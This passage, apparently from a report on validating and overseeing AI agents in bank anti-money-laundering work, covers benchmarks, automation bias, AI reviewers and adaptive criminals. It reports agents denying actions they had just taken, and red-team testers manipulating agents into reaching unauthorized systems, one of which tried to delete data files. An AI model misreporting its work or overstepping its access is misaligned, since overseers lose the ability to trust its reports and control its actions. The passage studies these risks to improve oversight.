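Hsu and colleagues want each bank to keep an "Agent Reliability Profile" for every agent it deploys, which records how independently the agent works, in what setting, with which actions and under which controls. A test can disprove each of these claims. If the profile limits a triage agent to cash-deposit alerts, for instance, the tester gives it a trade-finance alert and sees whether it stops.

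The profile also includes a rating of its evidence, which has three levels. At the lowest, the bank compiles the evidence from its own documents and configuration settings without running any tests. At the next, the bank tests the agent in its own environment, and at the highest, a qualified outside assessor runs the same tests. The overall level is that of the weakest part, so a profile with independently tested permissions but untested claims about where the agent operates gets the lowest level. To compare agents across banks, an assessor would run them in a shared test environment with hidden tasks that change over time.

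Hsu and colleagues borrow their measurements from Rabanser and colleagues, whose 12 metrics cover consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. Robustness is how well an agent copes with faults and changed conditions. Most models handled failed tools and rearranged data well, but some did worse when the researchers reworded the instructions. A bank can keep its instructions fixed, but it cannot control how a teller words a note on a customer's file.

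Rabanser and colleagues average the first three groups into one score but leave safety out, because an agent that behaves safely 99 percent of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1 percent would still have a high average. Hsu and colleagues keep every measure separate.

The profiles are a working draft from September 2026 and come without test results. The first trial would check whether two banks describe the same agent in the same words. Hsu and colleagues would drop the scheme if profiles proved expensive to produce or did not help anyone make a decision. They have not settled who would count as an independent assessor, which matters because banks and vendors have an incentive to rate their own agents favourably.

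### Tests on compliance work

Some published results come from developers testing their own systems, as in *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026), *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) and the cybersecurity study. Other researchers have tested models that someone else built. In *AMLBench* (2026), Fu, Xiang and colleagues had agents trace stolen cryptocurrency, and *ReguSim* (2026) covers detecting market manipulation. Huyut works for a Turkish bank but did not use its data or systems.

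The table uses the F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity into one number between 0 and 1 and is high only if both are high.

| Study | Who ran the test | Task | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* | The system's developers | Escalating laundering alerts | Alternatives the developers tested | F1 of 0.62 |
| *Detection, Attribution, Narration* | The system's developers | Finding money mules, whose accounts criminals use to move funds | Earlier process: 61% of alerts useful | Over 89% useful |
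| *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* | The system's developers | Triage of 1,247 cybersecurity alerts | Five other approaches | Seven missed attacks, far fewer than the others |
| Fu and colleagues | University researchers, with their own agent software | Tracing funds in 24 real thefts and frauds | Other language models, on the largest case | Found 60% of the relevant transfers in the average case |
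| *ReguSim* | The simulation's developers | Spotting manipulation in 900 simulated trading records | Logistic regression, a standard statistical formula | Language models' F1 was 0.18 to 0.29 lower |
| Huyut | A bank employee, independently | Following conduct rules in a simulated bank | The same models in five harnesses | Broke a rule in 9% of episodes |

The laundering-triage system reportedly performed best overall in its developers' tests. They made the language model cite evidence for each claim, then changed details of the case to see whether the recommendation changed sensibly. Its F1 of 0.62 is still far below what a bank would need before letting an agent close alerts. If the system's errors were evenly balanced, for every 100 alerts that needed escalating, it would miss 38 and escalate 38 others unnecessarily.

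The money-mule figures look better still. Monthly alerts rose from 211 to 302, useful alerts roughly doubled from about 129 to 269, and useless ones fell from about 82 to 33. Most of that gain probably came from a better detector, since the language model's job was to explain the detector's choices. Analysts said the explanations helped them quickly judge whether an alert was plausible.

In *ReguSim*, a formula of the kind banks have used for decades, and which SR 26-2 still covers, beat every language model on the same records. The models also did worse when neutral labels replaced names that hinted at a trader's role, so part of their apparent skill came from the names. The formula may have had an unfair advantage if it learned from the same simulation that generated the test, because real manipulators don't follow a simulation. A bank should still ask what its agent adds to a conventional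 score. *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026) finds limited evidence on this question for fraud.

The agent tested in *AMLBench* did much worse on the largest cases than on average. It ran on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, started each case from a few known transfers and decided which accounts to follow. Averaged across cases, 81 percent of the transfers it submitted were relevant, and it found 60 percent of the relevant transfers. But in the three largest cases, including the theft from the exchange Bybit, it found under 2 percent. Those three cases contain about 98 percent of the benchmark's relevant transfers, so the agent found fewer than 2 percent of the total. Most of what it submitted in those cases was right, but it stopped long before it had followed all the branches, within a limit of 50 rounds.

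Fu and colleagues ran the agent only once on each case, so the results do not show how much its output varies from run to run. Some of the misses were harmless. In one case, 192 of the 193 relevant transfers that the agent saw but left out had a value of zero. Tracing money through a bank would be harder in one respect, because a blockchain records every transfer publicly but a bank sees only its own side of a payment.

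*Co-Investigator AI* (2025) describes a system for drafting suspicious activity reports in which one agent writes the draft, a second checks it against the rules, and an investigator revises it. Huyut's results suggest that such a second check can help. When a copy of the same model reviewed each action, violations fell from 9.6 to 6.4 percent, and the agents did not refuse more legitimate requests. The reviewer did not help with the 14-day rule, presumably because it made the same counting mistake. Ordinary code should therefore calculate the dates and totals in reports on structuring, where they are the core of the evidence.

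Huyut did not put human staff through the same cases, so nobody can say whether 9 percent is worse than a bank's present record.

### When every agent passes and the group fails

These studies mostly test one agent at a time. Three researchers at the Spanish bank Santander argue that this can miss harm that appears only in the combined results. De la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero (2026), in *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory*, prove the point with a small lending example. Each agent scores an applicant by estimating creditworthiness and subtracting a penalty for uncertainty:

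score = estimate − λ × uncertainty,

where λ is the agent's caution. Suppose two applicants are equally creditworthy, with an estimate of 0.5, but one has a long credit history and the other has hardly any. Their uncertainties are 0.30 and 0.65. If λ is 0.3, their scores are 0.41 and 0.305. With a cut-off of 0.35, the agent approves the first applicant and rejects the second. The bank's check on each agent asks only whether applicants with the same score get the same decision, and every agent passes. Yet the bank as a whole turns away creditworthy people with short histories.

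The researchers then simulated 200 such agents over 400 rounds. The gap in approval rates between the two groups grew from 5 to 41 percentage points, although no agent violated the individual check. When a monitor tracked the overall gap and reduced the authority of the most cautious agents, the gap stayed at about 5 points.

The example shows less about groups of agents than the title suggests, because a single agent with that formula would discriminate too. The check was weak, and comparing each agent's approval rates for the two groups would have exposed the problem. The gap widened largely because the simulation was designed to make the agents more cautious over time. The agents were simple formulas, not language models, and the monitor received the true gap without delay or error. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits and present the simulation as an illustration.

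Testing agents one at a time can miss problems they cause together. Suppose one agent checks new customers, another scores their payments and a third triages the alerts, and each is slightly stricter with people who have few records. Recent immigrants could then lose their accounts far more often than anyone intended, and a validator who looked at each agent's consistency would see nothing wrong. To find the problem, the bank would have to compare outcomes for groups of customers at the end of the chain.

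Agents can also fail together because they share a component. Hsu and colleagues warn that when a bank's staff build thousands of agents on one platform, poorly designed access rights would affect all of them at once, and none of their individual profiles would show the problem.

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) extends the argument from one bank to the financial system. Nagaraj and Lee work at the Federal Reserve, but the views in the paper are their own. They adapt the standard formula for expected loan losses, which multiplies the chance of default, the share of the debt lost in a default and the amount owed. For an agent, they multiply the chance of a harmful action, its severity and how far the damage spreads. They then apply this formula to many agents built on the same language model.

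A lender with many borrowers can usually absorb a few defaults, because most borrowers fail for separate reasons. Suppose 100 banks each run an agent with a 1 percent chance of failing badly in a given month. If the failures are independent, ten or more agents fail in the same month less than once in a million months. If half of each agent's risk instead comes from a fault in a language model they all use, about one agent a month still fails on average, but in one month out of 200 all of them fail. Nagaraj and Lee call this risk non-diversifiable because adding more banks does not reduce it.

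Launderers could benefit even if no agent fails dramatically. They often spread money over several banks, and each bank's monitoring is another chance to catch them. If five banks each have an independent 50 percent chance of missing a scheme, all five will miss it about 3 percent of the time. If the banks share a blind spot because their agents run on the same model, the chance that all five miss it could approach 50 percent.

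Nagaraj and Lee conclude that monitoring cannot remove the shared risk and that regulators should limit dependence on any single model in advance. This result follows partly from their assumptions that some harmful actions are irreversible and that review cannot intercept them, which leaves only prevention. A check that stops a payment before it leaves the bank would count as prevention in their scheme, and Singapore's SAFR paper proposes this sort of control. Nagaraj and Lee's numbers are illustrative, and they describe calibration to real data as the main open problem.

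That calibration would have to start with a count of how many banks' agents depend on each language model. A bank can inventory only its own agents, so a supervisor would have to collect and compare the inventories.

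## Whether people can still challenge what agents do

Tests cannot rule out that the alert-triage agent misjudges launderers, so a bank relies on people to catch its mistakes. Validators provide effective challenge to the agent as a whole, perhaps a few times a year, while analysts challenge its individual recommendations throughout the day. To challenge the agent's argument for closing the bakery's alert, an analyst has to understand it, notice if it is wrong, and have the authority to overrule the agent.

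### Understanding a recommendation

After three roundtables with banks and insurers in late 2025, the Bank of England (2026) reported that participants no longer thought it tenable to insist on understanding how a complex AI model turns inputs into outputs. Several wanted more weight on testing, monitoring and guardrails. These firms would save work if supervisors agreed, but they describe the problem accurately.

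An analyst can challenge a single case without that kind of knowledge, just as they can review a colleague's work without seeing into the colleague's head. They read the file and check whether the evidence supports the conclusion. This works only if the file is true, and an agent's account of its own work may not be. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for February record that one member of the consortium, the Bank's discussion group with industry, suggested that tracking a language model's reasoning could help people assess how decisions evolved during AI development. But the agents in Huyut's simulated bank sometimes denied actions they had just taken.

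The log of tool calls is better evidence because ordinary software writes it, but it shows only which records the agent opened, not how much weight the agent gave them. An analyst could test the weight of a record by rerunning the case without it.

Analysts also have to stop assuming that whoever wrote a careful account of a customer has read the customer's file. That is usually true of a colleague, but a language model can write the same account without reading the file. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulation across the major economies, proposed in June 2026 that firms adapt their staff controls to agents and treat them as "synthetic employees". It dropped that advice in October and told firms to recognize that agents "do not reason like humans", according to The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*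 (2026). Banks can still limit an agent's login as they would a teller's, but a manager's sense of when a teller is bluffing does not carry over to agents.

### Noticing the wrong ones

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that measures how often financial-crime analysts catch an agent's mistakes. The closest evidence comes mostly from medicine, where people also look for rare, serious cases among many harmless ones.

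In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions supposedly from an AI system, 12 of which were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80 percent of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20 percent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82 and 45 percent. Experience made radiologists less likely to be misled, but banks often give the first review of alerts to new graduates.

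Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks and appeared when the AI alone was better than the people, presumably because people overruled it in the wrong places. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, before today's agents. People working with AI did better than people working alone, so a bank that adds an agent to its analysts may still gain, but it should not assume that having an analyst sign off on a good agent's decisions will improve them.

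Analysts find it harder to spot an agent's mistakes when those mistakes are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people look for tools in cluttered images, as a baggage screener does. The searchers missed 7 percent of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent did. People search less carefully when they seldom find anything. An analyst who reviews a triage agent is looking for laundering that the agent has already cleared, which is rarer than laundering itself. As the agent improves, its remaining mistakes become rarer, and so probably harder for the analyst to see.

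Repeated alerts also wear people down. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker and colleagues (2017) found that American primary-care clinicians were 30 percent less likely to accept a software reminder with each additional one they received in the same patient visit.

Banks buy agents to save staff time, which limits how long analysts can spend checking them. If analysts spend ten minutes on each of 100,000 recommendations a year, the bank needs more than eight full-time reviewers, and much of the saving is gone. If they spend one minute, a single reviewer can do it all, but only has time to read half a page, not to open the account. In the money-mule trial described earlier, analysts liked the language model's explanations because they could quickly judge whether an alert was plausible, but launderers also make their cover stories plausible.

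Analysts may also lose the skill to disagree. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies that doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI. The doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4 percent of these examinations before their centres introduced an AI aid and in 22.4 percent afterwards. The study was not a randomized trial, so something other than the AI aid may explain the drop. The FSB also lists deskilling among the risks of AI, according to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026). Deskilling would undermine a bank's fallback plan, because the analysts who are supposed to take over when the agent is off would have stopped investigating cases themselves.

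### Whether disagreement counts

In its June draft, the FSB described oversight as meaningful when people have "sufficient ability, authority, and incentive to intervene". The incentive is easy to neglect. If an analyst can accept a recommendation with one click but has to write a paragraph to reject it, and the bank measures them by cases cleared, they will accept nearly everything, however much authority they have on paper. The FSB suggested performance measures that reward the quality of oversight decisions. Requiring analysts to write a one-line explanation whether they accept or reject a recommendation would also help.

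The FSB wanted firms to investigate when staff consistently approve an agent's recommendations without modification. This is a sensible but ambiguous warning sign. If the agent is right 99 percent of the time, then in a month of 1,000 cases a perfect reviewer approves 990 recommendations, and a reviewer who never reads them approves all 1,000.

A bank can tell a careful reviewer from a careless one by planting wrong recommendations among the real ones. If it plants 20 in the month, the careless reviewer approves all 20. The bank has to remove them before anyone acts on them, and should vary them so that reviewers don't learn what a planted case looks like. This seems to be the most direct way to find out whether human reviewers catch errors, and it costs much less than reviewing every case twice.

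At TD Bank and NatWest, people noticed what was wrong but could not get anyone to act. An analyst who rejects the agent's advice on the same kind of customer ten times needs to be able to report the pattern to someone who can change the agent's instructions or withdraw its permission to handle such cases. The FSB's draft asked firms to record overrides, look for patterns and use them to improve both the agent and the oversight. A bank that rents its language model can change the agent's instructions, tools and permissions but not the model itself, which limits how far it can improve the agent.

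### What officials propose

*Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in May 2026 executives at the Bank of England and the FSB cast doubt on keeping a human in the loop as a way to govern AI. They suggested that firms' overall accountability matters more. On this approach, a senior manager would answer for the whole triage process, including how many alerts each analyst handles and what happens to analysts' objections. The bank would not claim the process was safe just because an analyst had approved each alert.

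Participants at the Bank of England's roundtables said that agents challenged the concept of a human in the loop, and members of its AI Consortium thought in February that the concept might become strained. But the Bank's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for June describe a workshop on explaining generative AI that still relied on a human in the loop, together with adversarial testing and auditable records of decisions.

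Making managers accountable gives them a reason to look for mistakes but doesn't help them find any. The FSB's June draft therefore set out several forms of oversight that a firm could combine. The firm can keep a person in or on the loop, or have people set the agent's limits and decide how much autonomy it gets. The FSB calls the latter "human-in-command" and recommends it for highly autonomous systems. The firm can also use a "kill switch" to stop the agent and let customers appeal against its decisions. The FSB said plainly that people cannot realistically monitor agents' decisions in real time as their use grows.

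In its final October guidance, the FSB asks for clear, risk-based triggers at which an agent must seek human approval, with more intensive oversight of riskier uses. It thus kept human approval but wants firms to focus it where the risk is higher. The guidance's 12 practices are voluntary, as DIGIT notes.

In alert triage, whether analysts can challenge an agent depends on what triggers their review. The agent's own report of low confidence is an unreliable trigger, because some agents are just as confident when they are wrong. Facts that the agent does not control are safer. Software could send a case to an analyst if the police have asked about the customer, if the sum exceeds a set amount, or if the agent never opened the account history. An analyst who sees 40 such cases a day, a good share of them real, is much better able to challenge the agent than one who sees 400 that are nearly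 all harmless.

People can also challenge an agent by attacking it. The FSB's report describes a large life insurer whose testers found that they could manipulate agents into trying to access systems they were not authorized to use. One agent tried to delete data files. A reviewer of individual outputs might not have discovered these problems for years, because reviewers, unlike testers, lack a reason to expect failure and the time to look for it.

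### What EU law will require

The European Union has made some human involvement a legal duty. Article 76 of its anti-money-laundering regulation (Regulation 2024/1624), which applies to banks from 10 July 2027, lets them make decisions through automated processes, including AI systems, on certain conditions. One condition is that the system may process only data the bank obtained under the regulation's rules on customer due diligence, the checks a bank makes on who its customers are and what they do.

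The bank also needs "meaningful human intervention" in decisions to start, refuse or maintain a customer relationship, to carry out or refuse an occasional transaction, and to increase or decrease the level of checks on a customer. The customer can obtain an explanation and challenge the decision, except in relation to a report of suspicion, which the bank must keep secret.

Closing an alert is not on that list. On a plain reading, a bank could let its agent close the bakery's alert with nobody involved, but would need to involve a person in closing the bakery's account. The law protects a customer the agent wrongly suspects more than it protects the public when the agent clears a launderer. Someone could argue that clearing an alert is a decision to maintain the relationship, since the bank would otherwise have reconsidered it, but that reads the words too broadly.

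The article does not define "meaningful". European data protection authorities addressed the same question in their 2017 guidelines on automated decisions. They said the review must be more than a token gesture, and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. This standard is close to effective challenge but does not require independence. A bank that plants wrong recommendations and keeps the results would have good evidence of whether its reviewers meet the standard, while an approval log alone would be weak evidence.

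### Whether AI can do the challenging

If people are too few and too tired, banks could have AI review the agents. The FSB's draft accepts that monitoring may sometimes have to be "performed by AI", as long as firms and individuals remain accountable. Some work on this comes from model validation, where developers have built agents to do the validator's job.

*Agentic AI Systems Applied to Tasks in Financial Services* (Okpala, Golgoon and Kannan, 2025) describes two "crews" of AI agents built at the American card company Discover. The modelling crew prepared data, chose and trained a model, evaluated it and wrote the documentation. The model risk crew then checked the documents against a modelling guide, rebuilt the model to see if the results matched, reviewed its assumptions, and fed it distorted data to see where it broke. In each crew, a "judge" agent reviewed the other agents' work and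 advised a human expert, who directed the process. The researchers tested the crews on data sets for card fraud, card approval and portfolio credit risk, and concluded that the crews were effective and robust.

The crews divide work much as a bank does, but their checkers are less independent of the builders than a bank's are. The second judge is a replica of the first with a background in model risk management written into its role, and both run on the same model, DeepSeek-R1. The same human expert oversees both the builders and the checkers. The replication agent rebuilds the model using the model type and settings chosen by the modelling crew, so a match shows that the work is reproducible but doesn't show that those choices were good. Okpala and colleagues estimate a 1 to 10 percent chance that an output misses expectations and give that as a reason to keep a person involved. The crews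 also ran on models that are now well out of date, so their weaknesses are little evidence of what current agents could do.

A more basic question is what the agents added. Ahmadi Achachlouei (2026), in *Separating Automation Gains from Agent Contributions in AI-Assisted Model Validation*, points out that Okpala and colleagues compared their modelling crew with solutions from the data-science site Kaggle and with automated model-building software, but never compared their risk crew with an ordinary automated workflow. When a bank introduces an agent, it usually also digitises its evidence and writes standard tests. Those changes save time and catch faults by themselves, so comparing the agent with the old manual process attributes their benefits to the agent.

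Ahmadi Achachlouei therefore uses three set-ups. P0 is validation as the bank does it now. P1 adds versioned records, compulsory tests and a fixed sequence of steps. It uses no language model, and only people can give approval. P2 is P1 plus one agent task. Comparing P1 with P0 measures the gain from ordinary automation, and comparing P2 with P1 measures the gain from adding the agent. The agent gets credit for detection only if it finds a fault that P1 did not report. If a simple test could have caught that fault, the bank adds the test to P1 for the next round and credits the agent once for finding it.

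The trial used six versions of an invented credit score with five planted faults. In one version, a wrong weight raised the score from 536 to 561 for an applicant who had used 90 percent of their credit limit. This put the applicant above the cut-off of 550, so the lender approved someone it should have declined. P1 caught this fault by running the formula on 40 test inputs, and it caught three of the five faults in all. It missed a developer's note claiming the score was well calibrated, although 45 borrowers in one group had defaulted against an expected 20. It also missed that a study of one input lacked the evidence needed to judge that input's effect on different groups.

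Ahmadi Achachlouei then scored five scripted reviewers, programs with known behaviour that stand in for good and bad agents:

| Scripted reviewer | All faults found | Faults found beyond P1 | What else the scoring exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 5 of 5 | 2 of 2 | Nothing |
| Repeats P1's findings | 3 of 5 | 0 of 2 | Nothing |
| Escalates everything | 3 of 5 | 0 of 2 | 12 unnecessary actions |
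| Reports harmless differences as faults | 3 of 5 | 0 of 2 | 9 false alarms out of a possible 14 |
| Believes the developer | 3 of 5 | 0 of 2 | Endorsed all 3 false statements |

A simple count of faults makes the four bad reviewers look equal and credits each of them with P1's work. Counting only new faults shows that they found none. After one round, the bank's workflow gained a calibration test, and the simple count for the reviewer that just repeats P1 rose from three faults to four, although the program had not changed.

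Ahmadi Achachlouei has not yet evaluated a real agent. Ahmadi Achachlouei also wrote the trial's faults, reviewers and scoring rules, so the trial shows only that the scoring can separate behaviours whose answers are known in advance. The planned pilot has 12 families of cases, and even with no failures in any of them, the true failure rate could still be as high as 22 percent.

Earlier versions of the test passed all their own checks, up to 62 out of 62, while containing nine defects. In one case, the program that compared the score with its reference never ran the score, so every comparison succeeded. Reviews led by the author with AI assistance found the defects. This hints that AI can help people challenge a test like this, but by the paper's own standard AI earns no credit, since nobody knows what the author would have found alone.

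The agent also has to save enough staff time to pay for itself. To find how much, Ahmadi Achachlouei divides the agent's cost per validation by the hourly cost of staff. With $100,000 of fixed costs spread over 20 validations, $100 of running costs each and staff at $150 an hour, the agent must save (5,000 + 100) / 150, or 34 hours per validation. The time people spend checking and correcting the agent must be subtracted from the saving. Alert triage has far more cases, and the same fixed costs spread over 100,000 alerts come to $1 each. With running costs of 20 cents per alert and staff at $60 an hour, the agent would have to save a little over a minute per alert.

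A bank could apply the same discipline to an AI that reviews its triage agent. Ordinary code can check whether the agent opened the account history, whether its totals add up and whether the customer is on a watch list. The bank should credit the reviewer only for catching wrong closures that this code misses.

### When the agent and its reviewer share a model

Suppose the agent wrongly closes alerts on 100 money launderers in a year, and its AI reviewer misses one mistake in ten. If the reviewer's errors are unrelated to the agent's, ten launderers get through. If 40 of the agent's mistakes come from a weakness both share, such as misreading a certain kind of trade-finance document, all 40 get through along with six of the other 60, for a total of 46, even though the reviewer appears just as careful.

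A second copy of the same model is the worst choice of reviewer, but it is still of some use. In Huyut's tests, it reduced rule violations by a third but did not help with the miscounted deadlines. Using a different vendor's model probably helps less than a bank might hope. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared several hundred models and found that on one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time. The overlap was larger between models that shared a developer or design, but the bigger and more accurate models made highly similar errors even when they shared neither. Better models may therefore be less independent reviewers of one another. These results come from test questions rather than alerts, so a bank would have to measure the overlap on its own cases.

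A bank could test an AI reviewer on two sets of known mistakes, one that staff invented and one of cases that the agent wrongly closed and second reviews caught. If the reviewer catches 90 percent of the invented mistakes but 54 percent of the agent's own, it probably shares the agent's weaknesses. But the agent's own mistakes may simply be harder to catch, so experienced investigators should judge the same cases for comparison.

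Several changes would make the reviewer more independent even if it runs on the same model. It can decide each case before seeing the agent's recommendation, so that it doesn't just adopt the agent's account. It can fetch its own records instead of relying on the ones the agent selected. The reviewer's instructions should be written by someone who is outside the team that built the agent and who does not report to the manager whose backlog the agent is clearing. Okpala and colleagues' second judge met neither of these organizational conditions, whatever model it ran on.

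If the agent and its reviewer come from the same vendor, one update can change both on the same day. If both become more lenient, they may disagree as often as before, and a bank that monitors only disagreements would miss the change. The bank could keep the reviewer on its old version until the agent has passed its tests on the new one, which would preserve a fixed point for comparison. A small group of analysts could provide another by investigating some alerts from start to finish without seeing what either system concluded. This would also maintain the skills the bank needs when it has to switch the agents off.

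## Criminals' agents and customers' agents

A bank can test, limit and switch off the agents it runs, but not an agent that a fraudster uses against it or one that a customer sends to pay her bills. These outside agents affect how well the bank's own systems work, because validators test those systems on past behaviour and the agents change how criminals and customers behave.

### What criminals have done with AI so far

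The best-documented cases are frauds in which AI imitates a person. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) gathered several from national authorities in 2025. In one, according to its *Horizon Scan AI and Deepfakes*, criminals used AI-generated copies of senior executives in a video conference to persuade a firm's chief financial officer to transfer $25 million. The authorities froze part of the money. In another, fraudsters made a fake news broadcast in which imitations of well-known presenters reported on a share offering by a fraudulent company.

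Europol told FATF that AI lets people with little expertise run convincing scams using ordinary commercial tools, and lets professionals who work for organized crime automate more of their attacks.

AI developers see some of the criminal use of their own systems. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its coding agent to steal data from at least 17 organizations and extort them, sometimes for more than $500,000. The agent helped choose which data to take and analyzed the victims' finances to decide how much to demand. In October, OpenAI estimated that people used ChatGPT to check for scams up to three times as often as scammers used it to run them. But a developer sees only its own users' activity, and a careful scammer's requests can look like ordinary letter-writing.

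Counts of AI-related crime are small but rising quickly. City of London Police recorded 956 AI-linked fraud cases in 2025/26, up from 193, according to a headline listed beside AMLP Forum's *FATF reports progress in strengthening global defences against money laundering*. The fivefold rise is a poor measure of the trend, because victims often can't tell whether a voice was synthetic and police may have become better at applying the label. Fraud as a whole makes up more than 40 percent of all crime in the United Kingdom, according to LatestLY's *FATF Warns of Rising Cyber-Enabled Fraud*, but nobody knows how much of it involves AI.

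In its spring 2026 risk report, the OCC wrote that AI "lowers the barrier to entry for threat actors", as quoted in RegReport's *New AI products on market present possible risks, benefits* (2026), and that it makes cyberattacks on banks and their customers faster, larger and more sophisticated. The OCC also found high levels of fraud, including impersonation scams by text message and social media, according to ProSight's *The OCC's Two-Sided AI Warning for Banks*. It expected some strain on AML compliance too, but Orrick (2026) attributes that warning to geopolitical tensions, not AI.

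There is much less evidence on laundering. In the fake-broadcast case, the fraudsters moved the proceeds into cryptocurrency and used deepfakes to pass the identity checks on their wallets. AI helped them launder money, but people ran the scheme. FATF lists end-to-end laundering by agents, with little human oversight, as a potential risk. It also describes four scenarios, three of which involve AI agents moving or disguising money. It says several of the four are "drawn from real-world cases" but does not identify which.

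Nobody appears to have published a confirmed case of an agent laundering money on its own. This is weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because developers can see what someone asks an agent to do but not where the money goes, and the banks that see the payments can't tell what started them. Banks planning their defences should assume that AI-assisted fraud is already a problem and that autonomous laundering is plausible.

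### Why an opponent undermines a back-test

A bank that back-tests a new detector on last year's payments assumes that next year's payments will not depend on which detector it installs. That assumption fails when criminals change their behaviour to avoid being caught.

Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2016) analysed this problem in *Strategic Classification*. An institution announces a rule for sorting people, and the people then alter their features to get a better result. In simplified form, a criminal with features *x* changes them to whatever *y* gives the highest value of

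G × f(y) − c(x, y),

where f(y) is 1 if the detector lets him through and 0 if it flags him, G is what getting through is worth to him, and c(x, y) is the cost of the change. He adapts whenever the cost is less than G.

Suppose a bank has 10,000 customers, of whom 100 are criminals. Its detector gives each customer a risk score and flags anyone above 60. The criminals' scores are spread evenly between 50 and 100, so the detector catches 80 of them in a test on past data. It also flags 2 percent of the 9,900 honest customers. Avoiding detection is worth $10,000 to a criminal, and lowering his score costs him $500 a point in effort and lost business, so he will lower it by up to 20 points. Once the detector is in use, the 40 criminals who scored between 60 and 80 will lower their scores enough to avoid being flagged.

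| | Criminals caught, of 100 | Honest customers flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off of 60, tested on past data | 80 | 198 | 29% |
| Cut-off of 60, after criminals adapt | 40 | 198 | 17% |
| Cut-off of 40, after criminals adapt | 80 | 792 | 9% |

The last row assumes that 8 percent of honest customers score above 40. A bank that expects criminals to adapt can still catch 80 of them by lowering the cut-off by 20 points, but it will question four times as many honest customers.

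Detection gets much worse when criminals can adapt more cheaply, even if the bank's software stays the same. If AI halves the cost to $250 a point, criminals can take 40 points off their scores. The detector with a cut-off of 60 then catches nobody, and the one with a cut-off of 40 catches 40.

The bank might not notice, because it doesn't know who the criminals are. It sees only that alerts fell from 278 to 238, which could also mean that it had scared criminals away. Clustering just below the cut-off would be a clue, because criminals have no reason to change more than they need to, and so the 40 who adapted would gather there. Below-the-line testing checks cases in that range, so it is more useful against criminals who adapt than against those who don't. The clue is weaker if criminals have to guess the cut-off, as they usually do, since banks keep their thresholds secret.

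Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) gave a more general account in *Performative Prediction*, which covers any model that changes what it predicts. They write D(θ) for the data that appear when a model with settings θ is in use. The bank wants a low value of

E[ ℓ(Z; θ) ], with Z drawn from D(θ),

where ℓ is the model's error on a case Z. A back-test of a new model θ₂ uses data from the period when the old model θ₁ was running, so it measures the error on D(θ₁). In the example, that error is the first row of the table, and the one the bank will live with is the second.

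### How often to revalidate

A bank should revalidate a detector more often when criminals adapt to it faster. Suppose the detection rate is 80 percent after each update and then falls by five points a month. With yearly updates, it drops to 20 percent before the next update and averages 50 percent. With quarterly updates, it averages 72.5 percent. SR 26-2 lets the timing of reviews vary with the model, so a bank can check its fraud detector every month and a stable capital model every few years.

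The bank also needs fresh labels to revalidate its models. Fraud labels arrive fast enough for monthly checks, but laundering labels do not, so a bank that retrained its laundering model every month would mostly be training it on its investigators' latest suspicions.

Frequent updates can also prompt further updates, because the data change in response to the model. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining settles down if this response is weak enough, specifically if ε < γ/β. Here ε measures how far the data move when the model changes, β how sensitive the model's training is to changes in the data, and γ how sharply the error rises as the model moves away from its best settings. Each update is then at most εβ/γ times as large as the one before. If that ratio is 0.5, an update that moves the settings by 20 points leads to one of at most 10, then at most 5. If the ratio is above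 1, the theorem does not guarantee that updates will shrink, and each may lead to a larger one.

A validator can't measure ε directly but can track the size of successive updates. Shrinking updates would support a longer gap between reviews. They would not show that the detector is good, because updates also shrink when criminals have found a blind spot and keep using it. The theorem also leaves out changes in criminals' methods that are unrelated to any one bank, such as those caused by a police raid or a new payment app.

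### Testing against a simulated opponent

Banks can estimate the second row of the table before launch by having a separate team, or an AI agent, play the criminal. FATF suggests using continuous attacks by testers and synthetic data to test how agents behave. The opponent works on invented accounts in an isolated copy of the system, with a fixed limit on changes to its behaviour, and the validator records how much detection falls.

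Such a test can change which system a bank chooses. Suppose detector A catches 80 of 100 criminals in the back-test and 40 against the simulated opponent, while B catches 70 and 60. A bank that relied on the back-test would buy A. The results should also include how much of its budget the opponent spent before it evaded detection, because a detector that forces criminals to give up most of their profit is useful even if it eventually fails.

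The budget is the weakest part of the design, since nobody knows what adapting costs real criminals. In the BIS simulation of a payment system, banks did much worse on unfamiliar types of scheme, even though the simulated criminals did not react. Validators should therefore keep some opponents hidden from the developers. They should also restrict access to the results, which would be valuable to a real launderer.

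Criminals can adapt to the alert-triage agent as well as to the detector that feeds it. The agent closes a case when it finds an innocent explanation, and FATF warns that generative AI can produce false paperwork to support one. Evidence that the customer supplied should count for less than evidence from a source the customer doesn't control. In one FATF example, a bank asked a suspicious company for photographs of its premises. The bank's software found that the background closely resembled a counterfeit document from an earlier high-risk customer, and the bank concluded that the business was probably fictitious. An agent that looked only at the photographs could have accepted them.

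### The customer's own agent

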